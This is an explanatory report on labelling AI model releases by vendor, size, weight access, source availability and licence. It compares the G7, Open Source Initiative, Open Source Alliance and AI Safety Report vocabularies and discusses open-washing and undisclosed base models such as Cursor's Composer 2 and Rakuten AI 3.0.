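# Labels for AI model releases: vendor, size, weight access, source availability and licence

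## What a release label has to keep apart

A release label is a short, fixed set of facts that a vendor publishes with an AI model: who made it, how large it is, whether outsiders can obtain its weights, which code and data come with it, and what its licence permits. Labels are needed partly because there are so many models. Alibaba counts more than 460 in its Qwen family alone, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Labels are also needed because many vendors describe a model just as "open", and a developer who takes that to mean "free to build a business on" may find that the licence restricts commercial use.

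### The parts of a release

A language model starts out as a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developer gathers a huge body of text, the training data, and runs training code that cleans the text and feeds it to the program in small batches. After each batch, the code adjusts the values slightly so that the program predicts the text a little better. The final values are the weights, also called parameters. A much smaller body of software, the deployment code, loads the weights and turns a user's input into the model's output. Anyone with the weights, the deployment code and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

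Hardware limits who can run a model, even when its weights can be downloaded. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1.56 terabytes. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted this in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* when the files went online in July. A person who opens the files sees numbers and cannot tell from them which books or websites shaped the model.

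A release label has to treat training code and training data separately. In a shared vocabulary for AI openness, the G7 digital ministers (2026) define training code to include the code that filters the data, the training program with all its settings, the testing code, and supporting pieces such as the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. An outsider who has the program but not its settings could fail to repeat the training run. Training data are harder to publish, because some of the text belongs to other people or contains private details. If a developer cannot share the data, the G7 asks instead for "data information", a full description of where the data came from and how the developer selected and processed them, with a list of the parts that others can download or buy.

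Next is documentation, mainly the model card, which describes the model and is usually on the page of a hosting site such as Hugging Face. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how complete a release is, adds a data card with summary statistics about the training data. It also requires both cards to carry an open licence of their own.

The last part is the licence, the legal permission to use all the rest. One licence may cover everything, or each part may have its own. The licence text on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page covers the weights, the configuration files, "inference and training code" and the documentation. That list defines the scope of the permission, but it doesn't show that every item has been released, since a company can grant rights over training code that it has never posted.

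The Mozilla Foundation's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* contrasts AI models with ordinary software, which has fewer parts and clearer borders between them: a programmer writes code, and a compiler translates it into a binary that the machine runs. The French consultancy inno3 tries to apply this scheme to AI by treating the weights as the binary, and the data and training scripts as the source code. The comparison helps, but inno3 goes too far in adding that nobody can modify weights without the information that produced them. Anyone with the weights and the code to load them can fine-tune the model by training it further on new data. But they cannot remove a source found in the training data and rebuild the model without it.

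### Three meanings of "open"

The analyst firm RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* dates the term "open source" to 1998. Program code either is open source or is not. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open source licences, ties the term in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) to the four freedoms to use, study, modify and share software without asking the owner. For ordinary software, a single check of whether the source code was available under an approved licence was enough to establish all four.

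A single check cannot show whether a model is open, because "open" may mean that anyone can download the weights, that the developer has published the code and data behind them, or that the licence allows free reuse. Vendors release models with almost every combination of these properties.

Kimi K3 has downloadable weights and a restrictive licence. Its predecessor, K2, had what Moonshot AI called a modified MIT licence, which added one paragraph about displaying the model's name to the short, permissive MIT licence. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells customers direct access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use of K3 if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months. This includes revenue unrelated to AI. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently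 display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. A bank that runs K3 only for its own staff therefore has nearly the freedom of the MIT licence, while a large cloud host may not sell access to the same model until Moonshot AI agrees.

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. eWeek notes that developers may use, modify and redistribute the model commercially if they meet the licence's conditions. But Qwen describes the repository as model weights and configuration files, which leaves out the training data and the training code. A researcher who suspects that the training data included benchmark questions therefore has no data to check. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for.

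The licence can differ between models in one family. Alongside the 27B model, Alibaba released the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that these weights carry a custom licence with its own revenue thresholds. It also reports that the downloadable model handles only text, while Qwen3.8-Max, the hosted product built on it, also accepts images. "Qwen 3.8 is open" is therefore too vague to be true or false, because it doesn't specify the model, or whether "open" describes the weights or the hosted service.

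Copyleft licences cause a different misunderstanding, because they are open source but not permissive. If a vendor released a model under the best-known one, the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone could use the model for any purpose and charge money for it, but whoever distributed a modified version would have to do so on the same terms. A company that wants to fine-tune a model on its private records and sell the result as a closed product can do that with an Apache model but would run into trouble with a GPL model. The G7's definition of an open source licence is easy to misread on this point, because it describes use and redistribution "without restrictions" and then refers readers to the GNU project's list, which includes many copyleft licences. According to inno3, courts have not yet decided if training on copyleft material makes a model's weights a derivative work, so a label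 that records the vendor's chosen licence leaves that question open.

*Nvidia lends support to OpenMDW licensing framework for AI models* warns organisations about releases in which an open source licence covers the software but the weights remain proprietary. Someone who sees a familiar open source licence on the project's code page can easily assume that it covers the model too.

The meanings agree at the two ends of the range. The Open Source Initiative lists Claude, Anthropic's model family, among the fully closed models, and the current Claude Fable 5.2 is the closed example below. Customers send it text over the internet and get text back. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in the United States, is at the open end. On 30 November 2026, its *Introducing Olmicro* announced the release of five small models with their weights, training data, training code and evaluation results. The release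 also includes 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Such material allows experiments that weights alone do not. For instance, researchers inserted new information into the training data of Ai2's earlier Olmo models and watched the models memorise or forget it.

Even for a fully open model, the licence has to be looked up separately. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reported an Apache 2.0 licence for Olmo 3, but a later release may have a different one. Scale also matters to a buyer, since the largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth of Kimi K3's count.

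### Open-washing

Because "open" has several meanings, a vendor can benefit from the goodwill attached to one of them while delivering another. Open-washing is presenting a model as more open than its released parts and licence make it. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) describes "release by blogpost", in which a company announces a model as open source and publishes a table of benchmark scores but little about how it built the model. The paper's leading example is Meta, which introduced Llama 2 as the next generation of its "open source large language model".

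The European Open Source AI Index compares Llama with BloomZ, a model from the BigScience research collaboration. People can obtain the weights of both models, though Llama's require a consent form. BloomZ came with the source code for training, fine-tuning and running the model, and detailed documentation of its data. For Llama, Meta shared only scripts for running it, and described the data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources".

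Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also explain why a model's licence should not be the only test of whether it is open. Under that test, a company can put an approved licence on the weights, the part that outsiders understand least, and keep everything else private. They compare this to fair trade coffee, a grassroots standard that large companies adopted and, in their telling, diluted. The European Union's AI Act gives vendors a further, legal reason to call their models open source, because it exempts some open source models from documentation duties.

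Companies clearly do describe their models this way, since the paper quotes them. The harms are less certain. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that open-washing draws attention and funding away from projects that really are open, which is plausible, but they haven't measured the effect. Intent is even harder to establish. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, point out that developers can have legitimate reasons to hold data back, including privacy and the consent of the people in the data. They add that companies benefit from this, because a respectable justification exists for almost any degree of openness.

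A label can avoid judging a vendor's intent, because anyone can compare the vendor's description with the vendor's files. The comparison also separates open-washing from restrictive licensing that a vendor describes accurately. Kimi K3 has a restrictive licence, but Willison gives Moonshot AI credit for consistently calling the model "open weight" and never "open source".

### Where standard documentation came from

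The idea of a fixed document that accompanies every model goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which nine researchers, most of them at Google, presented at a conference in January 2019. Electronics makers supply datasheets with components, and the researchers saw no equivalent for trained models. They were responding to a particular failure in face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial systems could not detect her face, and later work showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. These faults were discovered only after the products were in use.

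Mitchell and colleagues proposed a model card of one or two pages with nine sections. Most of the sections cover what the model is for, how well it works and for which groups of people. The "Model Details" section lists the developer, date, version, type of model, licence and a contact address. The original card therefore included two of the five fields of a release label, vendor and licence, but had no prompt for the number of parameters or for whether anyone could download the model. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that full details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they allowed companies to keep proprietary training techniques private.

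Model cards became common enough that *What's documented in AI?* (2024) could analyse 32,000 of them. They also grew longer, and the card for the large Qwen 3.8 model gives the number of attention heads in each layer and attaches twenty notes to its benchmark results. An engineer may want all of that, but a purchasing officer who needs only five facts has to search for them. A release label gives those facts in the same order every time.

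### The five fields and their readers

The fields are vendor, size, weight access, source availability and licence. Four kinds of reader come to them with different questions.

| Field | Developer | Buyer | Researcher | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Who fixes faults, and in which version? | Who is the other party to the contract? | Whose model do the results describe? | Who is answerable for it? |
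| Size | Will it run on the hardware at hand? | What will running it cost? | Which models make a fair comparison? | Is it large enough for rules on general-purpose models? |
| Weight access | Can we host and fine-tune it ourselves? | Are we tied to one provider? | Will the same model still be there next year? | Could the vendor withdraw it after release? |
| Source availability | Can we change how it was trained? | Can anyone check what went into it? | Can we repeat the training? | Is there evidence about the training data? |
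| Licence | May we ship a modified version? | Does our revenue or use trigger a condition? | May we publish an altered copy? | Does an open source exemption apply? |

The researcher's question about next year has come up before. Many research teams built their work on OpenAI's davinci text models, which OpenAI then retired, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse note that this put the reproducibility of a large body of work in doubt. A team that holds its own copy of the weights does not face that risk. The drawback, which the regulator's question in the same row raises, is that a vendor cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

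Weight access, source availability and licence need separate fields because a release can do well on one and poorly on another, as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B do. The technology lawyer Meeker made a similar point in *Toward an Open Weights Definition* (2023), which called for a standard meaning of "open weights". She wrote that developers and users were struggling without one, and that a definition would have to cover both the licence terms and what the licensor must disclose. She expected the disclosure part to be harder.

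No standards body, government or hosting site appears to have adopted a label with exactly these five fields, though existing schemes cover some of them. The G7 text covers weights, deployment code, training code, training data and use restrictions, but not vendor or size. The Model Openness Framework grades a release on 17 components, by RedMonk's count, which is far too many for a label. The European Open Source AI Index scores data, weights, code, documentation, access and licences separately, but does not score size. The closest match is a model catalogue at the City University of New York, where the CUNY AI Lab shows size, weights and licence together in each model's summary. A vendor who wants to publish a five-field label therefore has to define the fields itself.

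## Choosing the terms for degrees of openness

A vendor writing a release label has to define the fields but can use existing terms to fill them in. Four vocabularies for degrees of openness have appeared since late 2024, from the Open Source Initiative, the newer Open Source Alliance, an international report on AI safety, and the G7's digital ministers. They largely agree about models that nobody outside the company can download and models released with their data and code. They disagree about the models in between, which include most downloadable models.

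### The G7's four labels

The newest terms have the most official backing. The G7 ministers for digital affairs and technology adopted them in Paris on 29 May 2026, in a joint text called "Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language". The ministers treat openness as a spectrum and list five elements that determine a model's place on it: use restrictions, weights, deployment code, training code and training data. The four labels they built from these elements apply only to AI that the developer releases free of charge.

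| Label | Licence | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Yes | Yes | All |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Yes | Yes | All, except data that the developer cannot legally or technically share; data information takes their place |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Yes | Optional | Optional |
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use | Yes | Optional | Optional |

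The two lower labels can describe identical files. If a vendor replaces Apache 2.0 with a licence that excludes some businesses, countries or purposes, the model drops from Open Weights AI to Weights Available AI. A vendor moves up from Open Weights AI to Open Source AI by keeping the licence and publishing more. A vendor that could share the training data but chooses not to doesn't qualify, because the exception covers only data that is legally or technically impossible to share. The ministers don't say who would judge a claim of impossibility.

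Alongside the labels, the ministers ask people to say which degree of openness applies, "rather than using the term 'open' without further qualification". At a minimum, anyone who describes an AI as open should state which components are available and whether restrictions apply to them. Kimi K3 shows why the qualification matters. Moonshot AI's model card first describes K3 as "open-weight" and, a few lines later, as the world's first "open 3T-class model". One day after the weights went online, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) changed "open" to "open-source" when reporting the claim and gave the licence as modified MIT, a name that Moonshot AI had dropped after K2.

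The Vision is non-binding and does not change national law, so vendors can ignore it without penalty. Part of its authority comes from who helped to write it. According to the Open Source Initiative (2026), its staff worked on the draft for three months and joined the negotiations online and in Paris, where its executive director, Duane O'Brien, presented a summary to the ministers. The Initiative, which had its own definition to defend, describes the G7's criteria for Open Source AI as broadly the same as its own. RedMonk reads the document as implicitly rejecting existing definitions and proposing to replace "open source AI" with "open weights". The Initiative is right about the content of the criteria, but RedMonk's point is mostly about their effect, since it found hardly any models that meet them.

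### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. It starts from the four freedoms to use, study, modify and share, and asks what people need in order to exercise them. For ordinary software they need the source code, because that is the form in which a programmer would choose to change the program. For machine learning, the definition requires three things:

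- data information, detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system";
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data, under a licence that the Initiative has approved;
- the parameters, under approved terms.

The licence may oblige people to share modified versions on the same terms, so copyleft releases can pass.

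The same three requirements apply to a whole system, a model or a set of weights. "Open source weights" must come with the code used to produce them and information about the training data. A vendor who releases only a weights file under Apache 2.0 has therefore used an open source licence without releasing open source weights, at least by the Initiative's definition.

The G7 text differs from the definition mainly on data. The ministers want the data wherever sharing is possible and accept a description only for the rest, while the definition requires a description in every case. The most disputed part of the definition is whether a description should ever be enough, and that question belongs under the source availability field.

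Before the definition was released, volunteers tested it on real systems. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists five that passed: Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, Ai2's OLMo, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. Three others, including BLOOM, a large language model from the BigScience collaboration, would probably have passed under different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The Initiative doesn't treat these results as certification, and it reviews legal documents, not individual AI systems. There is no register of qualifying models, so the vendor decides whether a model qualifies and the reader has to check.

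The definition may also change. The Open Source Initiative invited people from academia, industry, government and civil society to a meeting in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October 2026 to examine the definition's impact (*Open Source AI Salon*, 2026). The meeting is the first in a series on the definition's future (*Open Source AI Salons*, 2026). A label that says "open source AI" should therefore include the definition's version number.

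### Two meanings of "open weights"

Most downloadable models come without training code or data, and several people have tried to give such releases a formal name. Meeker made the first proposal in 2023 with the investment firm OSS Capital, suggesting licensing terms close to the four freedoms but tailored to weights. The Open Source Alliance published a draft of its Open Weight Definition on 22 January 2025 and launched the definition on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris.

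The definition adapts the older rules for open source software with as few changes as possible. Belshaw's *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?* reproduces its ten criteria. The licence must let anyone redistribute the weights and must allow modified versions. It must not discriminate against any person, group or field of use, including business. The vendor must supply the weights in the form that practitioners use. Deliberately scrambled files and half-trained checkpoints don't qualify, and compressed versions are acceptable only if the vendor marks them clearly.

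The criteria don't cover training data or training code. In the Open Source Alliance's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* (2025), the group explains that these criteria protect two of the four freedoms, use and sharing, but not necessarily study or modification. The licence must allow modified versions, but the vendor doesn't have to hand over what someone would need to retrain the model from scratch. The group's convenor, Sam Johnston, presents the term in the Open Source Alliance's *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI “Open Washing”* (2025) as an honest option for vendors who can't or won't publish their data. The term's standing is doubtful, since the project's code page, OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, still has the status "Draft v0.1".

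The second meaning has no licence test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with advice from experts whom more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated. Their table of sharing options has seven levels, of which the first four are what people usually mean by "closed":

1. fully closed, where outsiders cannot use the model directly at all;
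2. hosted access through one application, such as the image generator Midjourney;
3. API access, where customers send requests through their own code, with Claude 4 as the example;
4. API access to fine-tuning, with GPT-5 as the example;
5. open-weight, where anyone can download the weights, as with Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1;
6. weights, data and code for download, with use restrictions, where BLOOM is the example;
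7. fully open, with the same parts and no restrictions.

Llama 4 is at the open-weight level even though the report describes Llama licences as restrictive. That makes sense for scientists who were worried about misuse, because a revenue threshold in the licence won't deter someone who wants to strip out a model's safeguards. For a bank's lawyer, the threshold may be the only thing that matters. Both uses of "open weight" are reasonable, so the phrase can be ambiguous on a label.

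### The example releases under each vocabulary

| Release | G7 | Open Source Initiative | Open Source Alliance | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No label | Not open source | Not open weight | API access |
| Kimi K3 | Weights Available AI | Not open source | Not open weight | Open-weight |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open Weights AI | Not open source | Open weight | Open-weight |
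| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Weights Available AI | Not open source | Not open weight | Open-weight |
| Olmicro | Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Open weight | Fully open |

The Olmicro row is based on the assumption that Ai2 has put open source licences on the weights, the code and the data. A use restriction on the weights alone would move the release from the top G7 label to the bottom one.

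The definitions disagree most about Kimi K3. Moonshot AI calls it "open-weight", which is correct by the Safety Report's usage but not by the other two definitions, because large companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3. The Open Source Alliance rules out any need for approval before deployment, and the G7 puts models with commercial restrictions under Weights Available AI. "Open-weight" is still far closer to the truth than "open source", but a large hosting company that took it in the G7's sense would wrongly conclude that it could sell access to K3 without a separate agreement.

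The two Qwen models differ only in the columns that depend on the licence. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the 2.4T model's custom licence requires a separate agreement for hosting services and coding assistants with revenue above $50 million a year. Qwen's code page lists both models under the heading "Qwen3.8 Open Models" and refers readers to the licence file with each set of weights. The heading is accurate, but readers have to check the licences to learn that "open" covers two quite different permissions.

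People often call any model without downloadable weights "closed", but in the Safety Report's table "fully closed" means that nobody outside the developer can use the model at all. Claude 4 is two levels above that, and Claude Fable 5.2 belongs at the same level as Claude 4 because customers also reach it over the internet. If customers could fine-tune Fable 5.2 through the API, it would be one level higher. The word "closed" doesn't distinguish these levels, and the difference matters to buyers.

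The Initiative's column has the same entry for four of the five models. "Not open source" doesn't distinguish Claude Fable 5.2 from Qwen3.8-27B, although buyers can run only the latter on their own machines. The definition separates open source models from the rest, as intended, but a label also needs terms to distinguish among the rest.

### How many models fall under each label

In the week after the ministers approved the G7's labels, RedMonk used them to sort its own list of 68 models. It found 28 closed models, 20 with open weights and 20 with weights available. None were Open Source AI, with or without open data.

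Three developers came closer to the threshold than the rest, but none met it. IBM publishes detailed documentation of its training methods but not the code, and Meta has published scripts for fine-tuning Llama but not for training it. DeepSeek went furthest by publishing code for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model learns from scores on its own outputs, but it left out the rest of the pipeline.

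RedMonk's count of zero open source models depends on which models it listed. It picked models it considered relevant to the market and left out OLMo and Pythia, which do provide data, code and weights, because they weren't competitive with the others. So the finding is only that no leading model was open source in mid-2026. The even split between the other two labels is more useful to a label writer. About half of the downloadable models on the list restricted use, so being able to download a model is a poor guide to whether you can use it as you like.

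By September 2026 the list had grown to 96 models. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* describes 51% of them as "open in some fashion", compared with 59% (40 of 68) in the earlier count. If RedMonk added 28 models and removed none, roughly 9 of the additions were open and 19 were closed. This probably reflects which models RedMonk chose to track over the summer, so it is weak evidence that the industry is becoming less open. The September figure also merges the two middle labels, so it can't show whether restrictive licences became more common.

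Even RedMonk has trouble keeping to the new terms. It describes K2, the predecessor of Kimi K3, as "open weights" but "importantly not open source", because K2's licence has an extra clause about displaying the model's name. Under the G7's terms, Open Weights AI requires an open source licence, so if RedMonk is right about the licence, K2 is Weights Available AI. RedMonk's shortcut for sorting models was to ask whether the Open Source Initiative had approved the licence. By that test, a model under OpenMDW, which was still awaiting a decision in September, could change labels without its vendor doing anything.

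### Whether "open source" suits AI

The Open Source Initiative argues that people need the same four freedoms with AI that they have with software, and that they can't study or modify a model properly with the weights alone. O'Brien adds that open source changed the software industry because everyone involved shared an understanding of what it meant. On this view, a strict definition of open source is valuable even if few releases and no leading models meet it, because it gives developers something to aim for and makes false claims easy to spot.

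Marcus argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that people can run an open-weight model and train it further, but can't customise it nearly as much as an open source one, and that outsiders can't investigate it nearly as well. According to OpenWeight, Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, thinks the old rules could cover AI without a new definition if people treated the software and the training data together as the source code.

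RedMonk argues that a yes-or-no term doesn't fit a model, which is a bundle of parts that vendors release in different combinations. It would like "open source" to describe only code again, so that missing data and use restrictions can't blur the term. The OSPO Alliance's slides (2025) report a more commercial objection, that the definition demands too much, since none of the top commercial releases fit it and developers have made thousands of variants of Llama without seeing its training code. The slides also show doubt among free software advocates, such as Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, who expects that it will take "at least a decade" to work out what respecting users' rights requires of training data.

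The Llama argument shows that people can modify a model without the training code, which nobody seriously denies, but it does little to address the freedom to study the model. The Initiative's case has weaknesses too. It justifies requiring training code by arguing that AI and software are "radically different domains" and that comparisons between them are rarely productive. If so, it's not obvious why a term from software should apply to AI. It also rejects requiring full training data on the grounds that this would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, but RedMonk's count suggests that the existing requirements have already done so.

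RedMonk seems right about present usefulness, and the Initiative seems right that the category is real, because Ai2 and EleutherAI have released models that belong in it. A label writer doesn't have to settle the matter. Nobody objects to "open source" as a description of a licence such as Apache 2.0. When the term describes a whole model, people may dispute it unless the vendor has also published the training code and data, and a vendor who has done that can list them instead.

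### One ladder or separate fields

The G7's labels form a single scale that ranks models by licence first. This most clearly disadvantages BLOOM. Its developers published weights, data and code, but its licence restricts some uses, so it gets the lowest label, as Kimi K3 does. The Safety Report gives BLOOM a level of its own above the open-weight models. Under the Initiative's test, BLOOM needed only a different licence to reach the top level.

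Moonshot AI released K3 with a technical report and, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), with parts of its infrastructure, including a communication library and tools for running AI agents at scale. The repository of Qwen's 27B model contains weights and configuration files. K3 therefore came with more engineering material, yet it ranks one rung lower. This fits poorly with the ministers' own principle that each additional component affects the degree of openness, because below the top two rungs an additional component has no effect on the label.

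The ladder leaves out many differences between releases. Among models with free weights and deployment code, the licence is either open source or restrictive, the training code is either public or not, and the developer publishes all of the data, a description of it or nothing. A rough count gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. The top two labels cover one each, Open Weights AI covers four, and Weights Available AI covers the other six, which range from a bare file of weights to a release as complete as BLOOM.

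The G7 typology has no label for closed models, which left 28 of the 68 models in RedMonk's test (41%) unlabelled. A company that sells copies of its weights would have no label either, because every label requires a release free of charge. These omissions are understandable, since the ministers set out to describe openness and said that the typology was not exhaustive. But a buyer comparing Claude Fable 5.2 with Kimi K3 needs terms for both, and also needs to know who made each model and how large it is, which the G7 labels don't cover.

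There is still a good case for a single summary term. People remember it, a journalist can fit it in a headline, and an official can cite it in a rule. Law needs categories because, for example, the EU's exemption for open source models has to either apply to a given model or not. A ladder also puts the terms in order, so a ministry could tell bidders to offer "Open Weights AI or better" and everyone would know which models were excluded. Separate fields don't rank models this way. Whether BLOOM is more open than Qwen3.8-27B depends on whether the person asking wants to inspect the data or build a business without conditions.

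The main argument for recording the licence, the weight access and the published code and data in separate fields is that a reader can work out from them which G7 label applies, and usually which term applies in the other three vocabularies. The label "Weights Available AI" alone isn't enough to identify the licence condition that caused it or the parts released with the weights. An entry such as "Apache 2.0; weights and configuration files; no training data" will also mean the same thing in two years, while any of the labels may have changed meaning. The Open Source Initiative is reconsidering its definition, the Open Weight Definition is still a draft, and the G7's text is not binding.

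The G7's minimum rule, to state the available components and any restrictions, in effect calls for fields, and a vendor can satisfy it without using any of the four labels. Fields and labels are compatible as long as the fields come first. A vendor can fill in the fields and then add the G7 term as a summary, with its source, as in "Weights Available AI (G7, 2026)" for Kimi K3. The G7's terms are the best choice for this summary because they separate restrictive licences from open ones, unlike the Safety Report's "open-weight", and because governments and the Open Source Initiative both support them. The G7's terms don't cover models without downloadable weights, so the vendor can use the Safety Report's terms for these, as in "closed, API access" for Claude Fable 5.2.

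## Naming the vendor and giving the size

Vendor and size, the first two fields of the label, are harder to fill in than they look, because several companies may have worked on one model and a model can have two correct parameter counts.

### Developer, publisher, host and base model

A model can involve up to four parties. The developer trains it. The publisher uploads the files for others to download. The host runs the model on its own computers and gives people access over the internet. If the developer started from existing weights, the fourth party is the maker of the base model, who trained them.

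Visitors to NVIDIA's *rakutenai-7b-instruct* page can try a model that specialises in Japanese. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, only hosts it. Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce group, developed the model by further training Mistral-7B-v0.1, from the French company Mistral AI. Calling it "an NVIDIA model" would be wrong, and "a Rakuten model" would be correct but incomplete. On another page, *minimaxai / minimax-m3* (2026), NVIDIA warns that the model, developed by the Shanghai company MiniMax, is "not owned or developed by NVIDIA". The host still matters because users have to accept NVIDIA's terms for the trial service as well as MiniMax's licence.

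Publishers are often individuals who compress or convert someone else's model and upload the result. Hugging Face (2026) found that independent developers' share of downloads from its site rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and counted more than 113,000 models derived from the Qwen family. The account name in front of a model is therefore a poor guide to who trained it. The description format *model.yaml*, which the desktop program LM Studio uses for its catalogue, handles this well by having separate entries for the model's name, such as "qwen/qwen3-8b", and the account that uploaded the files, such as "lmstudio-community".

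A workable rule for the vendor field is to begin with whoever trained this particular version, then add the base model and its maker, and then any publisher or host that is a different organisation. Compressing or re-uploading a model doesn't make someone its developer. If the developer started from scratch, the entry should include the words "no base model", because a blank could equally mean that the developer preferred not to mention one. (Laws have their own tests for who counts as a model's provider, and a company can be the developer on a label without being the provider in law, or the reverse.)

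The rule also has to cover models with several parents. TylorShine made *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR* by adding and subtracting the weights of three other models. Subtracting a version of DeepSeek V3 from Rakuten's newest model leaves roughly the changes from Rakuten's Japanese training. Adding those changes to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, should make it better at Japanese. All three count as base models, and TylorShine lists them all.

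### When the vendor leaves out the base model

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that the announcement did not name the base model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A developer called Fynn identified it within hours by routing the editor's traffic through a program that recorded each request. The requests contained the model's internal name, which Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026) gives as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast".

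Cursor then confirmed the finding. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), its vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and how well they would run in production. It trained the model further on a large body of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real sessions in the editor.

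Robinson's figure is a good reason to call Cursor the developer, but it has no bearing on whether to name the base model. Cursor started from parameter values that Moonshot AI had set, which would be true even if Cursor had done 99% of the computing. Cursor seems to have had permission to use the model. Huxiu reports that it did so under an authorised arrangement with the hosting company Fireworks AI, and Moonshot AI publicly congratulated Cursor. But Cursor's customers lacked information about the base model. One of them asked in the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* why the product didn't display the name Kimi K2.5, since Moonshot AI's licence requires this of large commercial products. Whether that condition applied to Cursor depends on its revenue and its arrangement with Fireworks AI, but a customer who doesn't know the base model can't raise the question. The later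 Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Rakuten's case is more awkward because GENIAC, a government programme for Japanese AI, paid part of the training cost. On 17 March 2026 Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest high-performance AI model, with "approximately 700 billion" parameters. In the announcement, Rakuten credited "the best from the open source community" but did not mention DeepSeek. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reports that developers identified the underlying model in less than a day from the configuration file that Rakuten had uploaded with the weights. Software uses this file to assemble the network, so it has to be accurate. The model type was "deepseek_v3", and the number of layers and their width also matched DeepSeek V3.

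A matching configuration doesn't quite prove that Rakuten's model is based on DeepSeek V3, since a company could copy the architecture and train its own weights. But Huxiu reports that Rakuten first replaced DeepSeek's MIT licence file with its own Apache 2.0 licence, then added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright after being criticised. It would be strange to add that notice to a model that used nothing of DeepSeek's. The evidence that DeepSeek V3 is the base is therefore strong, though the model card on Rakuten's account still lists only Rakuten as developer and no base model.

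Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, took support from the same government programme and was far more open about its base model. The announcement, *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026), names the base, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, in its opening paragraph and states that Sakana AI did all of the later training itself. It also compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of NVIDIA's own finished version. Disclosing the base lets readers see what Sakana AI's work added, and doesn't seem to have weakened the announcement.

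Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, is an intermediate case. Huxiu reports that Humain's representatives promoted humain-m3 in September 2026 as a "100% Saudi Model", until commenters noticed that its parameter counts were identical to those of MiniMax-M3. Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) reports that Humain's website disclosed the origin, and describes the model as commissioned by Humain and delivered by MiniMax. On that account, MiniMax may also have done much of the additional training, which Huxiu attributes to Humain. Only the two companies can say who did that training, and a label is a good place to say it.

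Applied to these models, the rule gives the following entries.

| Release | Vendor field |
|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Cursor; base model Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Rakuten; base model DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek), inferred from configuration file and notice |
| Sakana Namazu Small | Sakana AI; base model Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) |
| humain-m3 | MiniMax for Humain; base model MiniMax-M3 (MiniMax); host Humain Node |

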